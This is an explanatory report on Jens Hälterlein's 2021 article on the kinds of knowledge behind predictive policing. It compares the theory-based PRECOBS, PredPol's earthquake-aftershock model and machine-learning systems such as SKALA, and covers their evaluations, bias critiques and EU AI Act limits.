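# Jens Hälterlein on the kinds of knowledge behind predictive policing

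## The 2021 article and the question it asks

In 2021 the sociologist Jens Hälterlein, then at the University of Freiburg, published *Epistemologies of predictive policing* in the journal *Big Data & Society*. He argued that the computer systems police use to forecast crime rest on three kinds of knowledge. Some forecasts come from theories about why and where people offend. Others come from mathematics that scientists first developed for natural events such as earthquakes, and a third group comes from patterns that a program extracts from old records without any theory of crime. In his view, these differences affect the standing of criminology, which offences the police look for, and whether the people who act on a forecast can understand how it was produced. This report's account of his argument is based on the published abstract and on later works that describe the article.

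Predictive policing is the use of computed forecasts of crime to decide where, when or on whom police act. Perry, McInnis and colleagues (2013) use a wider definition in *Predictive Policing*, a guide for police agencies from the American research institute RAND, which also includes the use of statistical predictions to solve past crimes. They sort the methods into four groups: methods for predicting crimes, offenders, perpetrators' identities and victims.

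The term "predictive policing" is newer than the practice of forecasting crime. It is usually credited to William Bratton, chief of the Los Angeles Police Department until 2009. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, the US National Institute of Justice paid seven agencies to develop predictive models in 2009 and backed trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011. Companies followed, the best known of which was PredPol. It grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, and sold software that marked small areas of a city as likely sites of crime.

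Galis, Gundhus and Vradis (2025), in *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing*, call the concept of predictive policing ambiguous and warn that a criticism of one version may not apply to another. Colombia's national police, for example, have described their weekly heat maps of crime as a predictive model, but researchers consulted by the Colombian outlet Cerosetenta objected that part of the method only summarizes where crime had already concentrated. A map of last year's burglaries becomes a forecast only when someone adds a reason to expect next week's burglaries in the same streets. Hälterlein's article is about what such reasons consist of.

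### Places, people and the way from report to patrol

Forecasts differ first in what they are about. A place-based forecast estimates how much crime to expect in an area over some period, and usually produces a map of "hotspots". A person-based forecast estimates the chance that a particular person will commit a crime or become a victim of one, and usually produces a score or a list of names. The National Institute of Justice adds forecasts about groups and incidents.

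In *Prediction*, a handbook chapter on forecasting in criminal justice, Kilis, Gundhus and Galis (2025) cite Hälterlein for the distinction between forecasts about places and forecasts about people. They explain that forecasting for places requires assumptions about an environment and its weak points, and may draw on past crimes and social data about the residents. Forecasting for people involves finding patterns of behaviour typical of a group and then treating an individual as a member of that group. The second method is more delicate because a person can fit the pattern without ever having done anything.

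The path from a crime to a patrol is easiest to follow in a place-based system. Suppose a resident comes home, finds the back door forced and calls the police. An officer records the address, the type of offence and, since nobody saw the burglary, the hours in which it could have happened. A clerk or a program then converts the address into map coordinates and assigns the offence to a category. People have already made choices by this point. Kilis and colleagues stress that entering and standardising data often takes human labour and judgment, and that an organisation's purposes in building a database limit the patterns an analyst can later find in it.

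The record joins thousands of others, and the software divides the city into a grid. A predictive model, a formal procedure that turns data about the past into an estimate of future crime, then calculates the expected number of burglaries in each cell for the next shift or day. The software ranks the cells and marks the highest on a map. Departments that used PredPol received such maps as printouts. The Los Angeles department expected its officers to patrol the marked areas during their shifts, while the system tracked their cars by GPS.

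A forecast does not establish whether patrolling the marked cell does any good. In *Criminal Futures*, Egbert and Leese used three years of field research in Germany and Switzerland to study how police turn forecasts into preventive measures. Whatever officers record in the marked cell also goes back into the database, so the next forecast partly depends on where they patrolled in response to the last one.

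### What kind of knowledge a forecast is

In philosophy, epistemology is the theory of knowledge. The plural in Hälterlein's title means ways of producing knowledge, that is, what counts as grounds for a forecast and how the forecaster gets from those grounds to the forecast.

Suppose three programs predict burglary in the same map cell on the same night. The first uses a rule its developers took from criminology, for instance that burglars tend to return to a street where they have succeeded. Hälterlein calls this mathematical social science, which puts criminological theory into formal rules or equations. The second uses equations for earthquake aftershocks, with burglaries in place of tremors. This is social physics, which borrows its models from the natural sciences. The third uses machine learning. An algorithm fitted its rules to ten years of police records, so no one wrote a rule about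 burglars by hand. The three forecasts are equally right or wrong and send the patrol to the same homes, but a police chief who asks why the cell was marked will get three quite different explanations.

Hälterlein's question is therefore separate from the two that dominate public debate, whether the forecasts are accurate and whether they are fair.

Comparing forecasts with what happened gives a success rate, but that rate is hard to interpret because crime in any one small area is rare. In 2023 the American news outlet The Markup reported that fewer than half of one percent of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, were correct. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of common claims about AI, cites success rates of under one percent as evidence that such software was of little use. But suppose a town is divided into 2,000 map cells and has two burglaries a day. The average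 cell then has about a one in 1,000 chance of a burglary on a given day, and a cell with ten times the average risk has a one in 100 chance. A model that reliably found such cells would be wrong about them 99 times out of 100 but could still be useful. A success rate alone doesn't show whether the model does better than a simpler method, such as a map of last year's burglaries.

Fairness concerns whom the forecasts harm. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers disproportionately to neighbourhoods with more Black and low-income residents, although health surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Lum and Isaac blamed the records, and such records could skew any of the three kinds of model.

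The questions do overlap, though. In *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing*, Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel (2021) examine the assumptions that mathematicians build into crime hotspot models, rather than biased data. They conclude that these assumptions perpetuate racism in policing. If they are right, a department could remove all bias from its records and still have an unfair system, and someone would have to examine the theory inside the model to find out. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), drawing on a writer named Haskins, describes a separate problem with mathematics borrowed from seismology. Seismographs are everywhere and record earthquakes wherever they happen, but nothing comparable exists for crime.

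*AI Narrative Breakdown* makes a broader objection to this kind of knowledge itself. It argues that weather obeys physical laws and societies do not, so a calculation from social data is a true prediction only if the future is exactly like the past. That condition is too strict, because a forecaster of burglary needs only some regularity to last until next week, and one can check whether it does. The objection has more force against anyone who assumes that a seismological formula's success with earthquakes is in itself a reason to trust it with burglary.

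Such questions have had less attention in the literature than one might expect. Galis and colleagues report that Emils Kilis, in a review, found six kinds of critique of predictive policing: ameliorative, epistemological, ontological, organisational, legal or political, and a critique of exaggeration. The ameliorative critique, which aims to fix faults in the tools, appeared to be the most prominent among the most cited articles.

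Hälterlein names four respects in which the three epistemologies shape predictive knowledge, and the abstract lists their consequences in the same order. Genesis is the origin of the knowledge, which can confirm or alter the status of criminology within criminal justice. Scope is what the forecasts cover, since a system may draw police attention to some types of crime and criminal and leave out others. Intelligibility is whether a prediction has a meaning that people can grasp. Accessibility is whether professionals can understand the system they are supposed to rely on or face a black box. Commercial secrecy can make any kind of model inaccessible. Benbouzid's *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation* traces PredPol's algorithm to the work of a French seismologist and notes that the company kept its source code as a trade secret.

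### Hälterlein's work on security technology

Hälterlein worked on video surveillance before he turned to crime forecasting. According to his CV at Freiburg's Center for Security and Society, he studied sociology, political science and philosophy at Jena, held a doctoral scholarship there, and then worked on two research projects about automated video surveillance from 2011 to 2015. The first, MuViT, was a sociological study of software that recognises patterns and tracks people in video. The second, VideoSense, was an EU project on video analysis that would respect ethics and privacy. An article he wrote with Norma Möllers in this period examines the public debate over "smart" CCTV in Germany. He later led the project "Artificial Intelligence and Civil Security" at Freiburg, funded by the Fritz Thyssen Foundation.

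The 2021 article is one of several works on security technology in Hälterlein's publication list at Paderborn University. In 2018 he and Lars Ostermeier edited a special issue of the *European Journal for Security Research* on predictive security technologies. In 2020 he published a German article in the journal *Behemoth* on using AI to forecast security-relevant events. According to its subtitle, it studies expectations about the future and how they affect the practice of treating things as security problems. He wrote *The use of AI in domestic security practices* (Hälterlein 2023) for a handbook of critical AI studies. Two other 2023 articles are about epidemics, one on agent-based simulation in pandemic management and the other on conflicting values in epidemiological modelling. These are related to the crime article because, according to Kilis and colleagues, crime forecasters borrow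 from epidemiology as well as earthquake theory. Hälterlein's more recent work concerns military AI, including autonomous weapons, drone swarms and the European air combat project FCAS.

### Predictive policing in 2026

PredPol, the best-known predictive policing product, was already in trouble by 2021, when the article's abstract opened with predictive policing as a new panacea for crime prevention. The Los Angeles police had dropped PredPol in April 2020 without having been able to measure its effect on crime, and two months later Santa Cruz, the company's home town, banned predictive policing. The company, by then renamed Geolitica, lasted until 2023, when the police technology firm SoundThinking began to take over its engineers, patents and customers and announced that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has since 2 February 2025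 forbidden the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. It still allows systems that support a human assessment of verifiable facts linked to a crime. Offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Barkane and Buka (2025), in *Prohibited AI surveillance practices in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, call the bans partial because of their wide exceptions. The rule also covers only predictions about persons, so a program that only ranks grid cells by their risk of burglary generally falls outside it. The kind of model may also matter in law, because the Act's recitals exclude software that merely executes rules written by people from the term "AI system", and a forecast from a hand-written criminological rule might count as such software.

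## Forecasts from criminological theory and from physics

Mathematical social science and social physics both produce formal rules or equations, but they start from different places. A developer who works from criminology needs a claim about how offenders behave, while one who borrows from physics needs only crime data with a pattern like that of some natural process. An explanation of the pattern is welcome but not necessary for the forecast. The German program PRECOBS is a good example of forecasting from criminological theory, and PredPol of forecasting from physics, though both use the same finding about burglary.

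### Near repeats

Criminologists call a crime a near repeat if it happens soon after and close to an earlier crime of the same type. In burglary records from Merseyside, England, Shane Johnson and Kate Bowers found that the burglary rate within 300 to 400 metres of a burgled home stayed well above normal for one to two months. To check that such clusters are more than coincidence, researchers count the pairs of burglaries that lie within, say, 500 metres and seven days of each other. They then shuffle the dates among the addresses many times and count again each time. A street with many burglaries all year round produces a high count either way, so if the real records contain clearly more close pairs than the shuffled ones, the timing of the burglaries matters as well as the place.

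One explanation is that the first burglary causes the later ones, because offenders return. Benbouzid reports interviews in which burglars said they went back to a house if it had been easy to enter and they had not managed to carry everything off the first time. They also tended to work by neighbourhood. D'Orsogna and Perc (2014), in *Statistical physics of crime*, add that burglars learn about the property, the residents' schedules and any alarm during the first break-in.

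The rival explanation is that some targets stay attractive. A house with an unlit back door and nobody home until six will attract unconnected burglars, and the first burglary only reveals a risk that was already there. This fits routine activity theory, in which a crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to protect it, and rational choice theory, in which offenders weigh risk against reward.

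The two explanations require different policing. If burglars return, the risk fades and a patrol has to arrive within days. If the house is a good target, a patrol next month is as useful as one tonight, and a better lock may be more useful than either. Both explanations can be true of the same street, and police records alone seldom show which one applies.

### PRECOBS, from burglary to alert

PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System) is made by the Institut für musterbasierte Prognosetechnik, a company in Oberhausen. It turns the theory that burglars return into a checklist. Before the program is used, its developers examine local burglaries, usually from the past five years, for features that distinguish those with near repeats from those without. These features concern what was stolen, how the burglar got in, and the type of building or area. The developers call features that suggest a repeat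 "triggers" and those that count against one "anti-triggers". A smashed window can be an anti-trigger because it suggests an amateur, and the theory is about professionals who plan. The developers also map the districts where near repeats were common and keep those where a simulated trial on old data produced good forecasts.

When a flat in Stuttgart is burgled, the police enter the details in their case system, from which PRECOBS imports new burglaries three times a day. If the case matches the triggers and lies in one of the mapped districts, the software proposes an alert, which an officer known as the operator accepts or rejects. If the operator accepts it, the local station receives suggested patrol hours and a map with a circle of 500 metres around the flat, where it should expect a higher risk for seven days. Operators can also issue alerts for burglaries just outside a mapped district.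 In the first trial in Baden-Württemberg, they passed on 183 of 206 forecasts and told evaluators that they could usually see why the program had proposed an alert.

Because of the theory it relies on, PRECOBS is no use before the first burglary and of little use where burglaries are rare. In the rural district of Calw, only three of 69 burglaries during the trial fell in or near a mapped district, compared with about 64 percent of 274 in the city of Karlsruhe.

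### What the evaluations found

In *Beyond Effectiveness* (2020), Vepřek, Sibert and colleagues quote what a North Rhine-Westphalia police official told them about the basic difficulty of testing such a program: "we're working against our own forecast". If patrols prevent a burglary, the forecast looks wrong.

The Max Planck Institute in Freiburg, which studies crime and security, evaluated PRECOBS twice in Stuttgart and the Karlsruhe region. The first trial, in the winter of 2015–16, had no control group. Burglaries fell in Stuttgart, but they had also fallen the winter before. More encouragingly, the near-repeat pattern in the mapped districts, clear in earlier winters, was no longer statistically significant. In the city of Karlsruhe, the pattern weakened even though total burglaries rose by more than half. These changes are what one would expect if the alerts worked, but they could also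 have happened by chance.

For the second trial, in 2017 and 2018, Gerstner and Dohse set up an experiment, described in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (2023). After an operator accepted a forecast, a random number determined whether the local station received the alert, with a 50% chance either way. If the station received no alert, officers handled the burglary as they would have without PRECOBS.

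Among the alerts that the software proposed, 82 percent of those sent out had no further burglary in the circle that week, compared with 67 percent of the silent ones. Among the alerts that operators issued by hand, the figures were 73 percent for those sent out and 84 percent for the silent ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Gerstner and Dohse found a significant effect only after they adjusted for patrol density and for the distances to the nearest major road junction and to the mapped district. With those adjustments, sending out an alert prevented about 0.3 burglaries, compared with an average of 0.42 follow-up burglaries per silent alert.

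That estimate comes from an analysis that held patrol density constant, which removes part of the effect, because alerts are supposed to work by increasing patrols. There were also few burglaries to analyse, since burglary had dropped by about 20 percent in Stuttgart and 45 percent in the Karlsruhe region since the first trial. And because Gerstner and Dohse counted only burglaries inside the circle, they could not tell whether burglars had moved to the next town. Even if the estimate is right, preventing a burglary took a lot of police time. Police in Stuttgart recorded an average of 79 hours of work per alert, or about 270 hours per prevented burglary if the average effect held there.

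The experiment provides less evidence about the theory behind the forecasts. A third of the silent alerts proposed by the software had at least one follow-up burglary, so the risk was real, but comparing alerts with and without patrols can't show whether the triggers picked out the right burglaries. Gerstner and Dohse suspect that the location may matter more than the burglar's methods. If they are right, the most criminological part of PRECOBS, its assumptions about how professionals break in, contributes less than a map of past near repeats.

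### The aftershock model

PredPol's developers started from a formula instead of a burglar. A self-exciting point process is a model in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events nearby. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, gives its general form:

λ(s, t) = μ(s) + Σ g(s − sᵢ, t − tᵢ)

Here λ is the expected rate of burglaries at place s and time t, and μ is the background rate, which is what the rate would be if nothing had happened there lately. The sum runs over all earlier burglaries, with burglary i at place sᵢ and time tᵢ. Each earlier burglary adds an amount g to the rate, and this amount decreases with distance and time.

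Alan Hawkes introduced such processes in 1971, and seismologists developed them furthest. A large earthquake sets off smaller ones nearby over the following days and weeks, and these can set off others. In their models, the background rate represents the slow movement of tectonic plates, and a strong earthquake raises the expected rate of further earthquakes more than a weak one does.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the formula applies to burglary. It covers a single map cell, so distance drops out. The background rate is 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every 50 days, and a burglary t days ago adds 0.3 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1t) to the rate. After three days the addition is about 0.022, which brings the total to about 0.042, roughly double the background rate. The total falls to about 0.031 after ten days and is almost back to the background rate after a month. The 0.1 means that the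 addition shrinks by about a tenth per day. The 0.3 is the average number of further burglaries that one burglary directly sets off. Since those can set off more, an average chain has 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 burglaries, including the original one.

Contributions add up, so another burglary in the cell ten days ago would have raised the rate to 0.053. But a cell with a background rate of 0.06 and no recent burglaries would still rank higher on the patrol map, so a forecast of this kind always combines old hotspots and recent events.

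The two systems would justify an alert for this cell differently. A PRECOBS operator might say that the burglar levered open a terrace door and took only jewellery, which suggests a professional, and that professionals in this district tend to come back within a week. With the aftershock model, the only justification is that the burglary three days ago currently adds 0.022 to the cell's usual rate of 0.02. The model doesn't include a reason why a burglary should raise the rate.

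The mathematician George Mohler and colleagues applied the model to burglary in 2011, and their work became the basis of PredPol. D'Orsogna and Perc describe two changes the model needed. Crime varies with weather, season and time of day, so Mohler's team multiplied the background rate by a factor that changes over time. Seismologists had decades of research on how aftershocks die away, but nobody had a comparable curve for burglary, so the team estimated the shape of g from the crime records. Their procedure starts with a guess, calculates how likely each burglary is to belong to the background or to follow from an earlier one, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimate barely changes.

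There is some evidence that the combination works. In 2014 Mohler fitted a simpler version to 78,852 violent crimes in Chicago, using robberies, assaults and other offences as early signs of homicide. According to Reinhart, it forecast better than models with only fixed hotspots or only near repeats. In field trials that Mohler's team published in 2015, officers were randomly given either the computer's forecast or a crime analyst's each time, and could not tell which they had. According to PredPol's research, patrols in the computer's areas reduced crime twice as much. Benbouzid objects that these trials measured only very short-term effects, and some of the researchers had ties to the company.

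### The seismologist's second opinion

PredPol's team had adapted the method of David Marsan, a French seismologist at the University of Savoie. Benbouzid, who could not see the company's code, asked Marsan to run his own program on public crime data from Chicago, which the Californian researchers had also used. In Marsan's best model, earlier burglaries accounted for only 1.7 percent of later ones. He doubted that the method could do better than an ordinary hotspot map, although PredPol advertised its product as "More Than A Hotspot Tool".

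If the invented example used 1.7 percent (0.017) instead of 0.3, the burglary three days ago would raise the cell's rate only from 0.02 to about 0.021, too little to change any patrol plan.

Marsan sent his analysis to Mohler, who replied that the share varied greatly between cities and types of crime, from zero to one half, and that a simpler model might indeed be better in some places. He also suspected that Marsan's version, with more than 30 parameters, was fitting noise. He called separating true contagion from outside changes in the crime rate a somewhat open problem. Reinhart cites work on earthquakes with the same problem, in which a poorly fitted background rate led the model to count ordinary events as aftershocks. Similarly, if scaffolding made a street easier to burgle for a month, the resulting burglaries could look like contagion. The formula therefore does not settle the old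 question of whether repeat burglaries come from returning burglars or attractive targets.

Marsan and Mohler disagreed most about how to respond when burglaries in 2015 did not follow the pattern of 2014. Marsan, who had noticed the difference, told Benbouzid that he would have asked the Chicago police what had changed, perhaps how officers counted burglaries or how they patrolled. He thought Mohler's solution, a background rate that varies over time, made the model more flexible without explaining anything.

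Benbouzid attributes the difference to the consequences of a wrong forecast. Seismologists have to answer for a false earthquake alarm, which can empty a city, while a false burglary alarm sends a patrol car down a quiet street. Sean Malinowski, the Los Angeles police captain who first tried PredPol, told Benbouzid, "If honestly done, there are no bad predictions in crime control." The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one pair of scientists, and Marsan had spent only two or three weeks on data from a single city. His result shows that the aftershock term can be nearly worthless in a particular place, but not that it is worthless everywhere. Mohler's range of zero to one half suggests that a department should have the figure for its own city before it pays for the software.

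### Do burglaries behave like earthquakes?

*AI Narrative Breakdown* objects to the earthquake analogy in particular, arguing that societies obey no fixed laws. But the contrast between earthquakes and crime is less sharp than this suggests. Seismologists cannot reliably predict individual earthquakes. They expected one at Parkfield, California, in 1988, and it came in 2004. Researchers found the rule for how aftershocks die away by studying many sequences of aftershocks, not by deriving it from fundamental physics, so it is a regularity in the data, like the near repeat.

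D'Orsogna and Perc justify applying the earthquake formula to crime by pointing to similar patterns. Burglaries and gang violence cluster in time and space, and one event seems to trigger others nearby. Shootings that provoke revenge are perhaps the clearest example. The modellers do not claim that burglaries and earthquakes have a common cause. The formula is also practical because it needs little more than the time and place of each crime. It can estimate risk without first dividing the city into areas, and the way those areas are drawn can distort the results of other methods.

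Marsan raised a stronger objection. A fault line does not respond to a forecast, but burglars may notice the extra patrols and go elsewhere, and then the pattern that the model learned no longer holds. His comparison of 2014 and 2015 is consistent with this, though a change in how the police recorded burglaries could also explain it. In either case, a police department that uses the formula can't be as confident in it as seismologists are, and has to keep checking it against new crimes.

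### Physics or criminology?

The aftershock model is hard to classify using Hälterlein's distinction because it fits the theory of near repeats well. The background rate corresponds to targets that stay attractive, and the contributions of past events correspond to offenders who return. Reinhart justifies the two parts with these criminological ideas. One of PredPol's founders, Jeffrey Brantingham, is the son of two criminologists who pioneered the study of where crimes happen. Researchers have also used the formula to model meningitis cases and emails between army officers, so it isn't specific to any one science.

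One way to decide whether a forecast rests on criminological theory or on social physics is to ask what would happen to it if the theory were false. If new research showed that burglars never go back, PRECOBS would lose its rationale, and its triggers would become a list of unexplained correlations. PredPol's developers could leave their software as it was, because they estimated its formula from clusters that would still be in the records. By this test the aftershock model is social physics, even if criminologists can explain why it works.

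The same test has a different result for another family of models, which D'Orsogna and Perc also count as the statistical physics of crime. In these models, simulated burglars wander over a grid of houses and drift towards attractive ones. Each burglary makes the house and its neighbours more attractive for a while. On a fine enough grid, the rules turn into equations like those chemists use for substances that react and spread, and hotspots form by themselves. When the modellers add police, some hotspots disappear for good and others reappear nearby. Although the equations come from natural science, nobody would have a reason to write down these rules without three ideas from criminology: routine activity theory, near repeats and the broken windows theory, which holds that visible disorder invites more serious crime.

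Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel criticise models of this kind in their examination of twenty mathematical papers on crime hotspots. They object that the papers rely on broken windows theory without mentioning how controversial it is or how it has affected policing in Black neighbourhoods. The models also treat location as neutral, although a long history of housing discrimination means that an American address often indicates the resident's race. Where police appear in the equations, their only effect is to deter crime, so the models leave out any harm police cause.

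These objections do not apply directly to the aftershock formula, which has no term for disorder or for the police. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* states that PredPol combined both kinds of model. If so, the objections would also apply to PredPol. Benbouzid describes only the aftershock formula, and outsiders could not check which account is right.

PredPol took the general form of its equation from seismology, but the numbers in it, and even the shape of the curve by which a burglary's influence fades, came from police records. Marsan compared the method to a neural network because the model "adjusts its own form", and Benbouzid treats PredPol as a case of machine learning. Past crime data also shaped PRECOBS, though to a lesser extent, because its developers chose the triggers by looking at which past burglaries had been followed by others.

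## Forecasts learned from data

In machine learning, an algorithm uses past data to find a rule for predicting the future, without a theory of crime or a formula borrowed from another science. PredPol's aftershock model learns partly from data, but its developers decided beforehand that the place and time of earlier burglaries matter and that their contributions should be added together. A machine learning algorithm works out such things from the data too. The statistician and criminologist Richard Berk (2021) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement* that the functions that connect inputs to outputs "are not specified in advance". He places models like PredPol's in a grey area between theories of crime and pure algorithms.

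### How a random forest produces a score

A random forest is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. To build a forest that predicts burglaries, developers need a table in which each row describes one map cell in one past week. Most columns describe the cell as known at the start of that week, such as the date of the last burglary, the distance to a motorway junction or the average income. The final column, called the label, records whether a burglary followed.

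Weeks without a burglary far outnumber weeks with one, so a program that always predicted "no burglary" would nearly always be right. Developers can avoid this by training on equal numbers of both. Suppose they have 1,000 rows of data, half of them with a burglary. For each tree, the algorithm draws 1,000 rows at random and can draw the same row more than once, so it leaves others out. It then picks a few columns at random and finds the question about them that best separates weeks with a burglary from weeks without. Asking whether income is above the median might produce groups with burglaries in 51 and 49 percent of rows, which barely separates the weeks. Asking whether there was a burglary in the previous 14 days might produce groups with 73 and 40 percent, so the algorithm would keep that question. It then repeats the search within each group, picking new random columns each time, until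 the groups are very small.

Berk gives the example of growing 500 trees. A single large tree fits many chance patterns in its data, but the random draws make the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel out.

Now take the map cell from the aftershock example, where a burglary three days ago roughly doubled the usual rate. Suppose it has had eight burglaries in the past year and lies 900 metres from a motorway junction. The average household income is €2,900 a month, and 12 percent of households moved in during the past year. An invented forest of five very small trees might treat the cell like this:

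| Tree | First question | Next question on that branch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Burglary in the last 14 days? Yes | More than 5 in the past year? Yes | Burglary |
| 2 | Junction within 1 km? Yes | Income above €2,500? Yes | Burglary |
| 3 | More than 10 in the past year? No | Over 15% new households? No | No burglary |
| 4 | Income above €3,500? No | Burglary in the last 7 days? Yes | Burglary |
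| 5 | Over 10% new households? Yes | Junction within 500 m? No | No burglary |

Three of the five trees predict a burglary, so the cell's score is 60 out of 100. The score is useful for ranking cells, but Berk warns that a forest's votes are not probabilities. The aftershock formula gives about a 22 percent chance of a burglary in this cell in the coming week. The forest's score is higher partly because half the rows in its training data had burglaries.

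In the aftershock model, the recent burglary's contribution explained the cell's score. Here, that contribution depends on income and, in a larger forest, on almost everything else in the table. If the last burglary in this cell had happened two months ago, trees 1 and 4 might have switched to "no burglary", and the score would have fallen from 60 to 20. The recent burglary would then account for 40 points. In an otherwise identical cell with an average income of €4,000, tree 4 takes its other branch, which might contain no question about recent burglaries. In that case, the same burglary would account for only 20 points.

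A complete answer for this cell takes five short paths, but for a real forest it may take 500 long ones, which few people would accept as an explanation. Even a complete answer wouldn't show why income matters, because the forest would be the same whether burglars prefer wealthier homes or insured households report more burglaries.

### A forest in a German police force

In *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing*, Egbert and Esposito (2024) studied a working system of this kind in the criminal police office of a German state. They conducted 47 interviews and spent about 75 hours observing the office and the local police who received its forecasts. Every week, the software gives each residential quarter, which has about 400 households on average, a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of domestic burglary. The score is again not a probability, and the office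 passes on only those that the algorithm classes as reliable enough. The software uses a random forest with police records of where and when burglaries happened and outside data such as household incomes. The police developed the software themselves, and data scientists on their permanent staff maintain it, so no company can keep the code from them.

Egbert and Esposito do not name the state, but their description closely matches SKALA, the system of North Rhine-Westphalia. Seidensticker and Schwarz (2022), in *Using Forecasting Methods on Crime Data*, describe SKALA from inside that state's criminal police office. SKALA has covered all 18,875 quarters of the state since 2021. In each police district, the office marks the roughly 1.5 percent of quarters with the highest risk, which would come to about 280 across the state.

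In their account, however, the random forest does less. The program first looks for near repeats within 500 metres and 14 days. The random forest then selects the social and economic variables most useful for predicting burglary, and a linear regression, which gives each variable a fixed weight, makes the forecast. An analyst could explain such a forecast fairly briefly by listing the variables that contributed most. Egbert and Esposito may have seen a different version, or the two pairs of researchers may have emphasised different parts of the system.

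### Is the forecast free of theory?

According to Kilis and colleagues, Hälterlein describes machine-learning models as conceptually indifferent to what they predict. In the invented forest, for example, replacing "burglary" and "income" in the table with the letters A and B would not change the trees the algorithm builds.

In 2015 North Rhine-Westphalia's interior ministry reportedly described its procedure in similar terms, as free of assumptions about content or theory. The state's criminal police office, Landeskriminalamt NRW, later used almost the same words to criticize the data-mining programs that companies were selling. Its final report on the pilot project, *Abschlussbericht Projekt SKALA* (2018), argues that statistics alone cannot distinguish a cause from a meaningless coincidence.

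"Free of theory" could mean that the algorithm contains no theory of crime, that nobody used one to choose the data, or that nobody needs one to act on the forecast. The evidence supports only the first claim, with some exceptions.

Kaufmann (2019), in *Who connects the dots?*, examined seven prediction programs and interviewed 11 experts, including developers, programmers and police staff. In one developer's program, the phases of the moon had proved useful for forecasting crime, although no research explained why. The developer guessed that people might see more on bright nights, but stressed that the program did not use the moon to explain crime. This example illustrates conceptual indifference, in which a variable can stay in the model because it improves the forecasts, whether or not it makes sense to a criminologist.

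Developers can still put theory into the program. Kaufmann reports that in some teams criminologists set the basic parameters, programmers translated them into code and police officers approved the result. Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. A police chief who considers a missed burglary ten times worse than a wasted patrol can get a different random forest from the same records. Machine learning is also not the only method that isn't specific to crime, since the same is true of the aftershock formula.

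The claim that no theory guides the choice of data is much weaker. Even in the moon example, someone had to give the program the moon's phases. For SKALA, the staff first derived hypotheses from rational choice theory, routine activity theory, the broken windows theory and several others. They then collected data to test them, including residents' ages, household types, and how many people moved in and out. Four of the seven people on the scientific team had a background in criminology or sociology. The staff also added some data to look for unexpected patterns, but followed up these patterns with further theory or data. Seidensticker and Schwarz confirm that the office deliberately avoided a purely data-driven approach.

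Some developers want all the data they can get, and one told Kaufmann that data collection should be "greedy". Others use only the type, place and time of each crime. All of them depend on what other people chose to record. One police officer told Kaufmann that about 20 percent of the police entered 80 percent of the information in the database.

Ciston, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?*, looked for such choices in the code of CivicScape, an American program that its makers partly published in 2017. CivicScape uses neural networks, another kind of machine learning, together with an aftershock model. One part of the code prepares data on complaints made to Philadelphia's non-emergency telephone line. It includes complaints about graffiti, illegal dumping, abandoned cars, broken street lights and street trees, but leaves out potholes, rodents and sidewalks.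 Ciston and colleagues see the broken windows theory in this selection. They ask what a tree that needs attention has to do with crime, and suggest that people who report one may live in a neighbourhood whose residents look after it. They also object that the code counts every complaint as 1, whether it concerns dumping or traffic.

The code is good evidence that people decided what the program would take into account, but weaker evidence about the forecasts. In the lines that Ciston and colleagues print, the total number of complaints excludes those about trees. The code also keeps separate counts for the other types, so the networks could have given them different weights in training. The published version was a demonstration without the police data or the adjustments for each city.

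CivicScape's makers also left out minor drug offences. They cited figures showing that Black Americans were 3.73 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although both groups used it about equally. This choice relied on knowledge of how police records come about, which no algorithm could have learned from the records alone.

A theory that guides the choice of data becomes part of the model only to a limited extent. Suppose a developer includes income because rational choice theory suggests that burglars prefer rich households. The forest may find the opposite pattern or not use income at all. It learns its patterns from the data, and the theory only limits which patterns it can learn. Theory has more influence on SKALA's search for near repeats, because the developers fixed the distance and the number of days themselves. Hälterlein's claim is therefore compatible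 with Kaufmann's findings only if it refers to the algorithm rather than the whole system that police use.

Officers also bring theory back in when they act on a forecast. Egbert and Esposito found that local police were largely free to decide what to do and often did nothing. But in one district, police sometimes set up checkpoints for particular vehicles, such as vans with Eastern European number plates. Other officers walked through the quarter and advised residents to lock their doors and windows, or demonstrated burglar-proof windows from a "prevention mobile". The software had forecast only where burglaries were likely. The police at the checkpoints added an assumption about who commits them, and those who demonstrated windows added one about how burglars get in.

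Kaufmann's interviewees disagreed about whether the program should supply such reasons. One thought nobody needed to know how an algorithm reached a good result. Another wanted software to suggest why burglaries were happening, so that an officer could better advise a woman whose flat had been burgled.

### Berk's case for judging by results

Berk does not consider the lack of a theory a defect in a forecast. A conventional statistical model is a claim about how the data came about, and if the claim is wrong, the model's estimates can mislead. A random forest is only a method of calculation and involves no such claim. Berk thinks it should be judged by how well it forecasts cases not used to train it and by whether it does better than current practice, not by whether it is perfect.

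He responds to the objection that such a model is a black box by arguing that the minds of judges and parole boards are black boxes too. He adds that an analyst can change a single fact about a case, such as making an offender ten years older, and see whether the forecast changes, as with the recent burglary in the example above. Experts can also study the code, he argues, unless a company keeps it secret.

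Berk has worked on such tools, including one for the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department that forecasts violence between partners. He expects machine learning to do best where many factors interact. In parole decisions, for instance, almost any method can recognise the most and least dangerous prisoners, and the better forecasts help with those in between. He is more cautious about forecasts for places. He writes that the few applications of machine learning in this area are recent, and that no method has proved generally more accurate.

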